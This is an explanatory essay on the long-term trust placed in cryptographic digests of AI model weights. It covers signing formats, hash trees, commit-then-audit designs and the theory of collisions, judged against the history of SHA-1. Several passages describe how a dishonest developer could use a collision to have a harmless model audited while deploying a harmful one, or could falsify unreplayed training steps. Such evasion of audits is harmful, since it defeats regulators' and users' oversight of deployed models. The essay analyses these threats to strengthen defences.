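# How long a cryptographic hash of AI model weights can be trusted, judged by the history of SHA-1

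## Model weights, hash functions and the records built on them

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's digest. Developers, auditors and regulators use digests to record which AI model they mean, because the model is far too large to put in a document. Suppose an auditor tests a model in 2026 and writes its digest in a report. In 2046, a court or safety agency has to decide whether an archived file is the model the auditor tested. By then the auditor may have retired and the developer may have gone out of business, and the report identifies the file only by its 64-character digest. An official runs the archived file through the same hash function and gets the same digest. How strongly this match shows that the file is the tested model depends on what attacks on the hash function have been found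 since 2026.

### Weights and their size

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Developers store them in one or more large files, and a program running the model uses them to calculate each piece of output. Nobody can recognize a model by looking at these numbers. When Google announced a tool for signing models, it described a model as "an uninspectable collection of weights" and warned that an attacker who tampers with it can seriously harm its users.

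The files are also very big. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its 2.8 trillion weights. The software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes when Moonshot released the model in July 2026. That is roughly four and a half bits per weight, since Moonshot uses a 4-bit number format. In a 16-bit format, the same weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. A copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face consists of 118 files, 96 of which hold weights, most of them about 17 gigabytes each.

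The number format can affect a model's file size more than the number of weights does. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters and MiniMax-M2 with 230 billion. The DeepSeek model still takes up less space (148.7 gibibytes against 214.3) because its files mix 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, while MiniMax's use 8-bit numbers.

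An auditor who relied on a model's name and size instead could confuse two models. Moonshot released the weights of a successor in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* again lists 2.8 trillion parameters. A record that mentioned only "Kimi, 2.8 trillion parameters" would fit both models. Keeping a full copy of the weights with every record would solve this, but each copy would take up a terabyte or more, and many developers will not hand over their weights.

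A 32-byte digest avoids both problems, because it fits on one line and a developer can publish it without publishing the model. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a research proposal for auditing AI services, depends on the second property. Under the proposal, the provider publishes a hash commitment, a value that ties the provider to one model while keeping that model secret.

### What a hash function does

Most records of model weights today use SHA-256, a hash function specified in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SHA-256 pads the file to a suitable length and cuts it into blocks of 512 bits, or 64 bytes. It mixes the first block into a fixed 256-bit starting value, then mixes the second block into the result, and so on to the end of the file. The last value is the digest. One 17-gigabyte file of Kimi K3 has about 266 million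 blocks. SHA-256 accepts files of up to 2^64 bits, more than a million times the length of the whole Kimi K3 release.

The same file gives the same digest on every computer. People usually write the 256 bits as 64 characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, so that each character stands for four bits. The Hugging Face user huggyllama, in *llama-7b / model-00001-of-00002.safetensors*, shared a weight file of 9.98 gigabytes, for which the site displays this SHA-256 digest:

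`d43476fdd2fca0c44d55ee930039dd5dafb6331764dc0b5e5f89c60b551fcc12`

The file is about 300 million times as long as the 32 bytes that stand for it.

A small change to a file does not produce a small change in its digest. Take a file that contains only the character 0 and another that contains only the character 1. Computers store these two characters as bytes that differ in a single bit. Their SHA-256 digests are:

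`5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9`

`6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b`

The two strings agree in 4 of their 64 positions, the average for two strings picked at random. Flipping one bit of one weight in a 17-gigabyte file changes the digest just as much. The block containing that bit changes the running value, and the hash function mixes every later block into that changed value. So nobody can tell from two different digests whether the files are almost identical or have nothing in common.

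The history of SHA-1 involves a handful of other hash functions, which differ in age and in the length of their digests.

| Hash function | Published | Digest length in bits | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1992 | 128 | 32 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 160 | 40 |
| SHA-256 | 2002 | 256 | 64 |
| SHA-384 | 2002 | 384 | 96 |
| SHA-3 (a family) | 2015 | 224, 256, 384 or 512 | 56, 64, 96 or 128 |

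The American cryptographer Ronald Rivest designed MD5. NIST published SHA-1 in April 1995 and added SHA-256 and SHA-384, both part of the SHA-2 family, in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2002). The SHA-3 family came out of a public competition, and NIST's *Hash Functions* presents it as an alternative to SHA-2. SHA-3's internal design is quite different, which would be useful if someone found a flaw in SHA-2.

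The length of a digest does not show which function produced it. The download page for Sigstore's *Model Signing* software package gives two digests for one file, one from SHA-256 and one from BLAKE2b, another modern function, set to the same length of 256 bits. Both are strings of 64 characters that look alike. A record therefore has to include the function's name as well as the digest, or the official in 2046 will have to guess. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) included "model hash value" and "model hash algorithm" in its voluntary list of what an inventory of an AI system should contain.

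### Signatures, time stamps and logs

A digest alone does not show who recorded it or when. The auditor therefore needs a provenance record, a stored statement that a model with this digest came from a given party at a given time. Three tools make such a statement harder to forge.

A signer computes a digital signature from a digest with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed that digest and nobody has altered it since. Because the signer signs only the digest, not the terabyte of weights, the signature would also be valid for any other file with the same digest.

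A time stamp is evidence from a third party that a digest existed by a certain date. Typically a time-stamping service receives the digest, adds the current time and signs the two together. A time stamp is stronger evidence than the date fields in most documentation, where the author could enter a wrong date.

A transparency log is a public list of signed entries that its operator can add to. Outsiders can check the whole history for changes, so nobody can remove an entry without being noticed. Google recommends such a log for model signatures because it stops an attacker from quietly giving one user a different model from everybody else.

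Regulators have begun to ask for records of this kind. The European Union's *Model Documentation Form*, a template for developers of general-purpose AI models, has a field for evidence of a model's provenance and authenticity, and gives a secure hash as its example for models distributed as files. Under the EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers who sign the code keep earlier versions of this documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. For a model released in 2026, that period ends in 2036, only halfway to the date in the auditor's case.

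### What a digest identifies

A digest identifies an exact sequence of bytes, which is narrower than what most people mean by "the same model". The difference matters because people constantly repackage models.

Repackaging a model can change its file digests without changing any weights. In a forum thread, *Confused about all the files in a LLM Model*, a user noticed that the download for one Mistral model contains three numbered weight files and a single file that looks like the three joined together. If it is, the download contains the same weights twice, under four different digests. Lossless compression also changes the digest, but restoring the original file byte for byte brings the original digest back. *NeuralZip* (2026), a paper on compressing model weights, cites a method that shrinks a language model to 70% of its size with no loss of accuracy.

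Other repackaging changes the weights permanently. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* is a copy of Kimi K3 with its weights rounded to about 2.5 bits each to save storage. Nobody can recover the original weights from the rounded ones, though the copy may still behave much like the original. If the archive in 2046 holds only such a copy, its digest will not match the auditor's, and the official will not be able to tell from the digests whether someone tampered with the model or only compressed it.

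Researchers have looked for ways to recognize a model after changes like these. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that cryptographic hashes stop matching after any modification, and proposes a score computed from patterns in the weights. The paper also reports that models trained independently by different teams can share the most obvious pattern, so the score has to separate out what is specific to one set of weights. A method like this can support the claim that one model descends from another, but an auditor still needs a digest to confirm that the archived file is the one tested and not a later model derived from it.

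A matching digest also doesn't show that the model is safe, or even that it is the model its developer meant to release. If an attacker planted a hidden behavior during training, the digest of the resulting weights is as valid as any other. Google says its own signing scheme protects users only if nobody has compromised the systems on which the developer trained the model. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a signature, users of public model-sharing sites have no indication that an uploaded model matches what came out of training.

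A model's behavior also depends on more than its weights. The Kimi K3 release has 22 other files, including settings and short programs that prepare text and images for the model, and users can choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning before it answers. An auditor who wants the test to be repeatable has to record these files and choices too. Signing tools cover all the extra files with one signed list, called a manifest, but the user's choices at run time are not in any file of the release.

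### From "same digest" to "same weights"

Suppose the auditor recorded everything properly and the archive kept the original files. The official in 2046 compares two digests, and how long the result can be trusted depends on whether they match. If the digests differ, the files differ, and no future discovery can change this, because a hash function always gives the same output for the same input.

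Matching digests are very strong evidence, but not proof, that two files are identical. There are only 2^256 possible SHA-256 digests, while a file of 9.98 gigabytes has about 80 billion bits and so can take 2^(80 billion) different forms, which means that enormous numbers of files must share digests. A randomly damaged file would still match the original digest with a probability of only about one in 10^77, and even the much shorter MD5 is adequate against accidents. The danger comes from people who look for a matching file on purpose, for instance a developer who wants to pass off a different model as the one the auditor approved.

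The record is protected against them because nobody knows a feasible way to find such a file. What is feasible depends on the methods and computers of the time, and official assurances can fall behind. In the 2012 edition of its standard, NIST still called it infeasible to find two files with the same SHA-1 digest, although it had deprecated SHA-1 the year before. Researchers published two such files in 2017, when SHA-1 was 22 years old. The auditor's digest has to last for 20 years, so it matters how long a matching digest can be trusted to mean that the weights are the same.

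## How digests of model weights are made and recorded today

The Kimi K3 release has 118 files, so an auditor who wants to record all of it needs either 118 digests or a way to combine them. OpenSSF Model Signing, a public format for this, has existed since 2025. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (2025), describes the format as one for models of any type and size.

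### Signing a model and checking it

The free software that goes with the format hashes every file in the model's folder, including the settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces the model can process. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its digest, and the developer signs the manifest once. If someone later changes a single weight, that file's digest no longer matches the manifest, and if they also correct the manifest, the signature no longer matches.

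The program saves the list and the signature together in one small file, by default `model.sig`, and does not change the model's files. Writing the signature into a weight file would change that file's digest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why simpler signing methods suit models badly. If a developer signs the whole release as one block, they have to process all of it again after editing a settings file, and a user who needs only one file has to download everything to check it. If the developer signs each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files from several releases into a model that nobody released.

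The developer can sign with a key it already has (the software's examples use elliptic-curve keys), but by default the program uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the signature to that account. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then enters the signature and certificate in its public transparency log, and the signature file includes proof of the entry. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this proof lets users verify the model even after the certificate expires.

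The log does not record signatures that developers make with their own keys. It protects a developer only if someone reads it, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch for entries in their name that they did not make.

To verify a model, the program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes every file again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. In a Red Hat demonstration on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model, the program reported a mismatch after one settings file was deleted. The official in 2046 would therefore need the complete files and software that can still read the format and compute the same hash function.

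Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option, available since version 1.1.0, that tells the program to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. With this option on, an extra file could sit next to the model without causing an error. *Releases* also describes a bug fixed in version 1.0.1. When verification failed, the command-line program also printed that it had passed, and reported success to any other program that had called it. An automated system could therefore have accepted an altered model without any weakness in the hash function.

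### Users and permitted hash functions

The format has many contributors, including Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, but that doesn't show that they use it. Version 1.0.1 provides better evidence of use. Its developers restored support for signatures from before version 1.0, though these were only a few months old, because production systems already depended on them. They reproduced the old behavior "bug for bug" so that those signatures would still verify. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when a developer uploads a model to a sharing site, when a company chooses it for an application, and when someone builds another model from it.

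In April 2025 the software offered SHA-256 and BLAKE2, a family of modern hash functions that includes the BLAKE2b mentioned earlier. Version 1.1.0 added BLAKE3, the successor to BLAKE2. SHA-1 is not an option. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) reports that another Sigstore tool, a signing program, no longer has SHA-256 built in as the only choice. This makes it easier to change the hash function for new records, but digests already published still depend on the function used to make them.

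### Hash trees and chunked hashing

SHA-256 has to process a file's blocks in order, so only one processor can work on a given file at a time. The usual solution is to cut the file into chunks, hash them separately and then combine the digests.

Sigstore published timings from a single run of an early version of the model-signing software. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, signing the 14-gigabyte model Falcon-7B took 12.2 seconds with one method and 2.1 seconds with another that split files into 1-gigabyte pieces and hashed them in parallel. On a machine with two virtual processors, both methods took about two minutes. At the fastest of these speeds, signing the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about four minutes, if the disks could read that fast. On the two-processor machine, it would take nearly four hours.

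A plain list of chunk digests is enough for parallel hashing, but arranging the digests in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes it easier to check one small part of a model against a single short digest. The digests of the first two chunks, h₀ and h₁, give a parent H(h₀ | h₁), where H is the hash function and | joins two strings. The next two digests give another parent, and so on. The parents are then paired in the same way until only one digest is left. This digest is called the root, and publishing it commits the publisher to the contents of every chunk.

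Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, explains how to check a single chunk. The checker hashes the chunk, joins the result with the neighboring digest in the tree, hashes the pair, and repeats up to the root. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of chunks. If Kimi K3 were cut into 1-megabyte chunks, there would be about 1.56 million of them, and checking one would take 21 steps. The checker would need the chunk and 21 neighboring digests, which take up 672 bytes. If the digests were instead kept in a plain list and all hashed together, the checker would need the entire list, about 50 megabytes.

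If someone replaces a chunk and the root stays the same, two different inputs must have produced the same digest at some step on the path from that chunk to the root. An attacker therefore can't replace a chunk without changing the root unless they can break the underlying hash function. This assumes that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a chunk of data. Well-designed trees prevent that by adding one marker byte before hashing a chunk and a different one before hashing a pair. BLAKE3 builds a tree of this kind internally from chunks of 1,024 bytes, which is why it is fast on machines with many processors.

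### A worked example: AFTUNE

AFTUNE, from March 2026, uses a simple form of chunked hashing. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed it for clients who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on the client's data, and who never see the weights. AFTUNE hashes arrays of numbers, such as one matrix of weights, and not files:

1. Write the array out as one long row of numbers.
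2. Cut the row into m chunks of equal length (the last may be shorter).
3. Hash all the chunks at once on a graphics processor, to get h₀, h₁ and so on up to hₘ₋₁.
4. Join these digests in order and hash the result: H(h₀ | h₁ | … | hₘ₋₁).

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights in a 16-bit format fills 33.6 megabytes. It splits into 4,096 chunks of 4,096 numbers (8,192 bytes) each, and the chunks' 32-byte digests total 131,072 bytes. Only the last step, hashing those digests together, has to run in sequence, and it handles 1/256 as much data as hashing the matrix directly. Jin and colleagues use BLAKE3 by default and also allow SHA-256.

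Hashing still slows training, because AFTUNE repeats it throughout. With the default settings, fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B took 17% longer than without any records. Recording less often reduced this to 11%. Hashing typically accounts for most of the extra time.

A record of a chunked digest must also include the chunk size and the order of the data, as well as the name of the hash function. Jin and colleagues used chunks of 4,096 numbers for Qwen, 3,072 for a Llama model, and 2,048 and 1,024 for two image models. If an auditor cut the matrix above into chunks of 3,072, there would be 5,462 chunks and a different final digest, even though the weights and the hash function were the same. The official in 2046 would see a mismatch and might suspect tampering.

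Hashing arrays has an advantage over hashing files, because splitting or joining weight files changes the file digests but not the digest of each array. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard that expires on October 2, 2026, specifies array hashing. It applies SHA-256 to all the weights in a fixed order or, for large models, builds a tree with one digest per layer. Under the draft, whoever compresses a model by rounding its weights signs a statement with the digests of both versions and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. If the signer was trustworthy, the official could use this statement to tell an honest compressed copy from an unexplained one. The OpenSSF software cannot yet hash single arrays, only whole files and pieces of files.

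### Model hubs and torrents

Most people who download open weights never check an OpenSSF signature. They rely on the identifiers their download site provides, and Hugging Face's identifiers use two hash functions of very different strength.

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed by Git, a version-control system. Git names each saved version, called a commit, with a digest. Hugging Face uses 40-character SHA-1 digests. A user who wants one exact version of a model gives its digest as the "revision". The user can instead give a label such as "main", which moves to the newest version whenever the owner changes something.

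Git handles very large files poorly, so the weights are stored outside the repository. In place of each weight file, Git stores a small text file called a pointer, which contains the real file's SHA-256 digest and length. The digest shown on a weight file's page comes from this pointer. Red Hat reported in 2025 that Hugging Face recommended splitting weights into files of around 20 gigabytes. Kimi K3's 17-gigabyte files are consistent with that recommendation.

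A revision identifies the weights through a chain of digests. The commit's SHA-1 digest covers a list of files, this list identifies each pointer by another SHA-1 digest, and the pointer contains the SHA-256 digest of the weights. An auditor who records only the revision is therefore relying on SHA-1, even though each weight file has a SHA-256 digest. Small files, such as settings and short programs, usually have no pointer, so Git identifies them by SHA-1 alone. The auditor can avoid relying on SHA-1 by copying the SHA-256 digests into the report and hashing the small files separately, or by using an OpenSSF manifest, which covers both. The manifest does not entirely replace the revision, because the signing software leaves out Git's own files, which contain the model's version history.

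Some developers have released weights through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. The French company Mistral AI announced Mistral 7B in September 2023 with little more than a BitTorrent link, and xAI released Grok-1 by torrent in March 2024. Because the pieces come from strangers, the downloader's program has to check each one. In the original version of BitTorrent, a torrent contains a list of SHA-1 digests, one for each piece, and the link contains a SHA-1 digest that covers the list. The Mistral and xAI links both use this version. Version 2 uses SHA-256 and hash trees, but updating the software does not change the digest in an existing link, so someone who kept only one of these links has a SHA-1 record of the weights.

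### Publishing a digest first and facing an audit later

In all these cases the person checking has the files. A company that sells access to a secret model will not share them, so its customers cannot tell whether it has replaced the model with a cheaper one. Several research designs require the company to publish digests first and later show that its model matches them.

*IMMACULATE* and AFTUNE apply this to AI services, and AFTUNE also covers fine-tuning. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) applies it to training a model from the start, as Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, did in 2020.

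| Design | What the company commits to | When | Assumption about the hash function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berghoff | Training method, digests of the data, and weights at the start and at checkpoints | Before the checker chooses which parts to examine | It is "cryptographically secure" |
| *IMMACULATE* | The full-precision model, then the scores behind each answer | At deployment, then with each answer | The commitment is binding and hiding |
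| Jin and colleagues | The base model, then intermediate results | Before any contract, then during the work | Attacks on it are out of scope |
| Liu and Sharma | Starting weights, training state and update program, then every training step | In the first record, then as training runs | Nobody can feasibly find a collision |

In Berghoff's proposal, the developer puts this information in a hash tree and signs the root. A checker then repeats the training from the recorded start to see whether it produces the same weights. Repeating everything takes as much computation as the original training run, so Berghoff also describes a partial check, in which the checker repeats only some of the stretches between checkpoints. This partial check may well miss a falsified stretch. If a developer falsified 5 of 2,500 stretches and the checker repeated 50, the developer would escape detection with a probability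 of about 90%.

Berghoff also assumes that the same training steps always produce exactly the same weights. On large systems they often do not, because processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. A checker who compared the digests of recomputed results would accuse honest companies. Jin and colleagues therefore use digests only to confirm that nobody has altered the stored data. A protected area of the provider's processor checks the calculation itself by repeating part of it, and the client accepts small numerical differences.

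*IMMACULATE* deals with rounding in a similar way. With every answer, the provider returns a digest of the scores from which the model chose its words. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only after it has the answer and the digest. The provider must then prove how far those scores are from the ones its full-precision model would have produced. That model stays secret, but the provider cannot swap in another because it published the model's digest at deployment. Such a proof takes hundreds of times longer than the answer did, but few are needed. If the provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and an audit has a 1% chance of catching a dishonest answer, about 3,000 audits will expose the provider with 95% probability.

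Liu and Sharma try to repeat training steps exactly. They save the compiled program that updates the weights, so that a later replay runs the same instructions. Each step's record contains the digest of the previous record, so nobody can remove or replace a step without breaking the chain. A computation on each finished record determines whether the step will be replayed, and the trainer therefore cannot know in advance which steps are safe to falsify. In their tests, about 1% of steps were replayed. Hashing all the weights after every step would be too slow, so most records contain only the digest of a much smaller summary of the weights. The full weights are hashed when the trainer releases a checkpoint. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer.

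Some assumptions in the table are more demanding than others. "Binding" means that the company cannot later present a different model for the same digest, and "hiding" means that the digest does not reveal the model. *IMMACULATE* describes the usual way to achieve hiding, which is to hash the data together with a secret random number. Its detailed procedure does this for the scores but hashes the model without a random number. Nobody could work out the weights from such a digest, but anyone who already had a copy of the model, for example because it was leaked or open, could confirm that the provider was using it.

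In all four designs the company both chooses the data and computes the digest, so it could in principle prepare two versions that share a digest before publishing anything. Liu and Sharma therefore assume that an attacker cannot find any two inputs with the same digest. They state this as a mathematical axiom, with no time limit. Sharif's draft says more cautiously that the collision resistance of SHA-256 is sufficient for "current threat models". The difference hardly matters to a customer who audits a service next week, but a regulator who wants to reopen a case in 2046 needs the assumption to have held for twenty years.

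### How long the records have to last

An old digest is also useless if nobody has kept the data it was computed from. AFTUNE's default settings store 206 gigabytes of data for 2,048 training examples on Qwen3-14B, and a later audit needs that data as well as the digests. *IMMACULATE* lets the provider delete its records of an answer after a set time if no one has asked for an audit.

EU rules likewise require documentation to be kept longer than running records. The code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to keep model documentation, including any digest given as evidence of authenticity, for ten years. The EU's AI Act sets the same period for the technical documentation of high-risk AI systems, but requires their providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The code's ten-year duty doesn't cover weight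 files, so a developer could comply with it and still delete the weights, leaving a regulator with a digest and no file to compare it with.

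## Collisions, second preimages and which of them a record must withstand

Even if the archive has kept the weights, a matching digest in 2046 is good evidence only if nobody could have made a second file with the same digest. Making such a file is much harder for an outsider who must match a digest already printed in the auditor's report than for a developer who can prepare two files before the audit. The SHA-1 collision that researchers published in 2017 showed that the developer's task was feasible, but it did not make the outsider's task feasible.

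### Three games between an attacker and a checker

Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, define the security of a hash function H through games. The attacker is a program A, and A(x) is its output when a checker gives it x. W is a file of fixed length that the checker picks at random.

| Game | The attacker receives | The attacker must produce | Probability of winning |
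|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage | The digest H(W) | Any file with the digest H(W) | Pr[H(A(H(W))) = H(W)] |
| Second preimage | The file W | A different file with the digest H(W) | Pr[A(W) ≠ W and H(A(W)) = H(W)] |
| Collision | Nothing | Any two different files with the same digest | Pr[A produces such a pair] |

A hash function resists preimages, second preimages or collisions if no attacker with a realistic running time has more than a tiny chance of finding one.

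Rogaway and Shrimpton define seven versions of these games, which differ in whether the file and the hash function are fixed or random. One version is closer to the auditor's case than the second row of the table, because a weight file is not a random string. In that version, the file is chosen first and can be any file. The checker then picks a hash function at random from a family of functions, and the attacker has to find another file with the same digest under that function.

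Collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance in both of these versions. If a program can find a different file with the same hash as a given file, an attacker can produce a collision by choosing a file and running the program on it.

Second-preimage resistance does not imply collision resistance. Rogaway and Shrimpton show this by changing a good hash function so that a file of only zeros and a file of only ones get the same digest. This creates a collision that everyone knows. But a long file picked at random will almost never be one of those two, so second preimages are as hard to find as before. Nobody would use such a function, but it shows that one known collision need not endanger any other file.

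Second-preimage resistance implies preimage resistance only if the files are longer than their digests. For a digest of m bits and files of ℓ bits, Rogaway and Shrimpton prove that

Adv(preimage) ≤ 2 × Adv(second preimage) + 2^(m−ℓ),

where Adv is the best chance of winning in about the same running time. The proof turns a preimage finder into a second-preimage finder. Given a file W, hash it and pass only the digest to the preimage finder. If several files share this digest, the finder cannot know which one it came from, so at least half of its successes will be files other than W. The last term covers the files that share their digest with no other file, of which there are at most 2^m. One of Kimi K3's 17-gigabyte files has about 136 billion bits, so for SHA-256 this term is 2 to the power of 256 minus 136 billion, which is zero for every practical purpose. For very short files the term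 matters. A "hash function" that simply returned a 256-bit file unchanged would have no collisions at all, and anyone could read the file from its digest.

Preimage resistance does not imply second-preimage resistance. If a hash function ignored the last bit of every file, finding a file with a given digest could still be very hard, but flipping the last bit of a known file would immediately give a second preimage.

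### Collisions exist, but nobody knows one

Every hash function that accepts files longer than its digest has collisions, because there are more possible files than digests. For SHA-256, at least two of the 2^257 − 1 strings of 256 bits or fewer must share a digest. A short program that just printed such a pair would produce a collision every time. That program exists mathematically, but nobody knows which strings to put in it.

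Rogaway (2006) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that collision resistance is awkward to define formally. The statement "no efficient program outputs a collision" is false for every hash function in use. Cryptographers mean that no such program is "known to man", but mathematics has no standard way to express what people know.

The traditional solution is to define collision resistance for a large family of hash functions. The checker picks one member at random and tells the attacker which, and a short program can't store a collision for every member. But NIST did not publish SHA-1 as a family. Rogaway considers treating SHA-1's 160-bit starting value as the choice of a member, but objects that NIST never said it had picked this value at random and that the value doesn't look random. Rogaway and Shrimpton also show that a family can be collision resistant for a random choice of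 function even if second preimages are easy to find for one function in it.

Rogaway's solution is to keep the single hash function and change the theorems. The usual theorem is that if an attack on the system exists, then a program that finds collisions exists. This is trivial for a single function, because such a program exists whether or not there is an attack. Rogaway gives explicit instructions for turning any attack on the system into a collision, so that anyone who knows the attack can also find a collision.

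His first example is the method behind model signing, in which the signer hashes a file and signs the digest. Suppose a forger produces a valid signature on a file that the signer never signed. If the file's digest equals that of some file the signer did sign, the two files are a collision. If not, the forger has produced a signature on a new digest and has therefore broken the signature scheme itself. This gives

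Adv(forging a signed file) ≤ Adv(forging a signed digest) + Adv(finding a collision).

The argument that nobody can replace a chunk in a hash tree unnoticed without a collision has the same form.

Rogaway never defines when a function such as SHA-1 counts as collision resistant, and he expects some readers to find this suspicious. He replies that this style of proof never sets such a threshold for other cryptographic tools either. His approach has an advantage for long-lived records, which he illustrates with factoring. If a signature scheme is safe as long as nobody can factor huge numbers, and people take 100 years to learn how, the scheme protects its users for those 100 years. Similarly, a proof can show that a record is safe until someone finds a collision in SHA-256. It cannot show when that will happen, and the only evidence comes from attempts to find one.

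### Binding and hiding

Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, compare a commitment to a locked box. The sender puts a message in the box and hands it over, and later hands over the key. In between, the sender can't change the message and the receiver can't read it. Xie, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *A2-DIDM*, a system for proving who trained a model, state the two properties formally for a commitment computed from a message W and a random value r:

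- Binding: nobody can feasibly find two different pairs (W, r) and (W′, r′) that give the same commitment.
- Hiding: given a commitment to one of two messages of equal length, nobody can feasibly tell which of the two it is.

The simplest commitment to a model is its plain digest, H(W). A developer who can open this commitment as two different models has two files with the same digest, so the commitment is binding as long as the developer can't find a collision. Second-preimage resistance would not be enough, because the developer picks both files.

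Whether a digest hides the file's contents is a separate question. A 32-byte digest can't contain much information about a 17-gigabyte file, and even someone able to find preimages would almost certainly get a different file with the same digest. But as Halevi and Micali note, a receiver who suspects a particular message can hash it and compare. To do this with the plain digest of a secret model, someone needs a copy of the weights. Small files are much more exposed, because an attacker can try every possibility. For example, an auditor might publish the digest of a one-line file containing a test score, to keep the score secret until a hearing. If the score is a percentage with one decimal place, there are only 1,001 candidates, and a laptop can hash them all in well under a second. Plain digests also reveal whether a secret model has changed between two dates, since the same file always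 gives the same digest.

Developers can prevent such tests by picking a secret random 256-bit value r, publishing H(r | W) and revealing r only when they open the commitment. Anyone who wants to test a suspected file before then would also have to guess r, out of 2^256 possibilities. The developer must keep r for as long as the weights, because nobody can check the commitment without it. The record must also state the length of r. Otherwise the developer could claim that the same string of bytes was a short random value followed by one file or a longer random value followed by another, and so open the commitment in two ways without any collision.

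Halevi and Micali show that collision resistance alone does not guarantee that this repair works, since a hash function could resist collisions and still reveal some bits of its input. Nobody knows of such a leak in SHA-256, but a developer who uses the simple form is relying on an extra assumption. Their own scheme avoids it:

1. Hash the weights to get s = H(W).
2. Pick a random string x several times as long as the digest, and pick a function h from a simple public family so that h(x) = s.
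3. Publish H(x) and the description of h, and keep x secret.

To open the commitment, the developer reveals W and x. With 256-bit digests, the published part is about 290 bytes. Binding still depends on collision resistance, but hiding does not depend on the hash function's strength, so even a receiver with unlimited computing power would learn almost nothing from the commitment. This could matter for a model that has to stay secret until 2046, because a rival can copy the commitment today and attack it with the methods and computers of any later year.

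### Who chose the weights?

Shortly after the first collision attacks on MD5 and the first theoretical ones on SHA-1, Hoffman and Schneier (2005) advised engineers in *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* to find out who chooses the hash function's input. What the auditor's digest must withstand also depends on who chooses its input.

Suppose first that an honest developer trained the model and published its digest, and that an outsider wants people to accept a different file. The outsider had no influence on the weights, so they need a second preimage, which is another file with the published digest. A collision between two unrelated files would not help. If the developer has kept the weights secret, the outsider has only the digest and needs a preimage.

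If the developer is the one cheating, it needs only a collision. Before the audit, it prepares a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest. It gives the auditor the harmless model, and the auditor tests it, hashes it correctly and signs an honest report. The developer then deploys the harmful model and sends it to the archive. In 2046 the archived file has the digest given in the report, although the auditor never saw that file.

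The collision has to exist before the digest is published. If the developer published the digest of a single model in 2026 and learned how to make collisions only in 2036, it would be no better off than the outsider, because both would have to match a fixed digest. An old digest can therefore still be trusted after its hash function loses collision resistance, if someone can show that the digest was public before a method for making collisions was publicly known. Even then, the developer might have known a method earlier.

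Hoffman and Schneier listed seven ways internet protocols use hash functions. They concluded that collision attacks affect only two, digital signatures meant to hold the signer to a message and certificates issued by third parties, and only in limited circumstances. Schneier wanted everyone to start moving to SHA-256 at once because attacks only get better. But Hoffman saw no real-world harm yet, feared that a hasty change would cause confusion, and thought new protocols could still use SHA-1 if collisions did not affect them.

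Hoffman's position assumes that people know what a digest will be used for, but with model weights they often don't. A developer may publish a digest so that users can check their downloads, which requires only second-preimage resistance. An auditor may later copy the same digest into a report about that developer. That use requires collision resistance, starting from the day the developer made the files. Schneier's advice is safer for any digest that other people may reuse.

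### Four records

The table applies the question to four kinds of record. The last column assumes that collisions have become feasible and second preimages have not.

| Record | Distrusted party | Property needed | Effect of a collision break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download checksum | The download site, or anyone between it and the user | Second-preimage resistance | None, if the developer is honest and made the whole file |
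| Audit commitment | The developer | Collision resistance for binding; also hiding if the model is secret | The developer can have one model audited and run another |
| Training log | The company that trains the model | Collision resistance | The company can train on one set of data and later show another |
| Record for a treaty or court | The state or company that made the files | Collision resistance | The maker can produce a different file from the one recorded, or deny which one it meant |

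A download checksum helps only if the user gets it by a different route from the file, since an attacker who controls both can replace them. The "none" in its row also assumes that the developer is honest. A dishonest developer could use a collision to give one customer a tampered model, and a transparency log would not expose it, because both versions would match the same entry.

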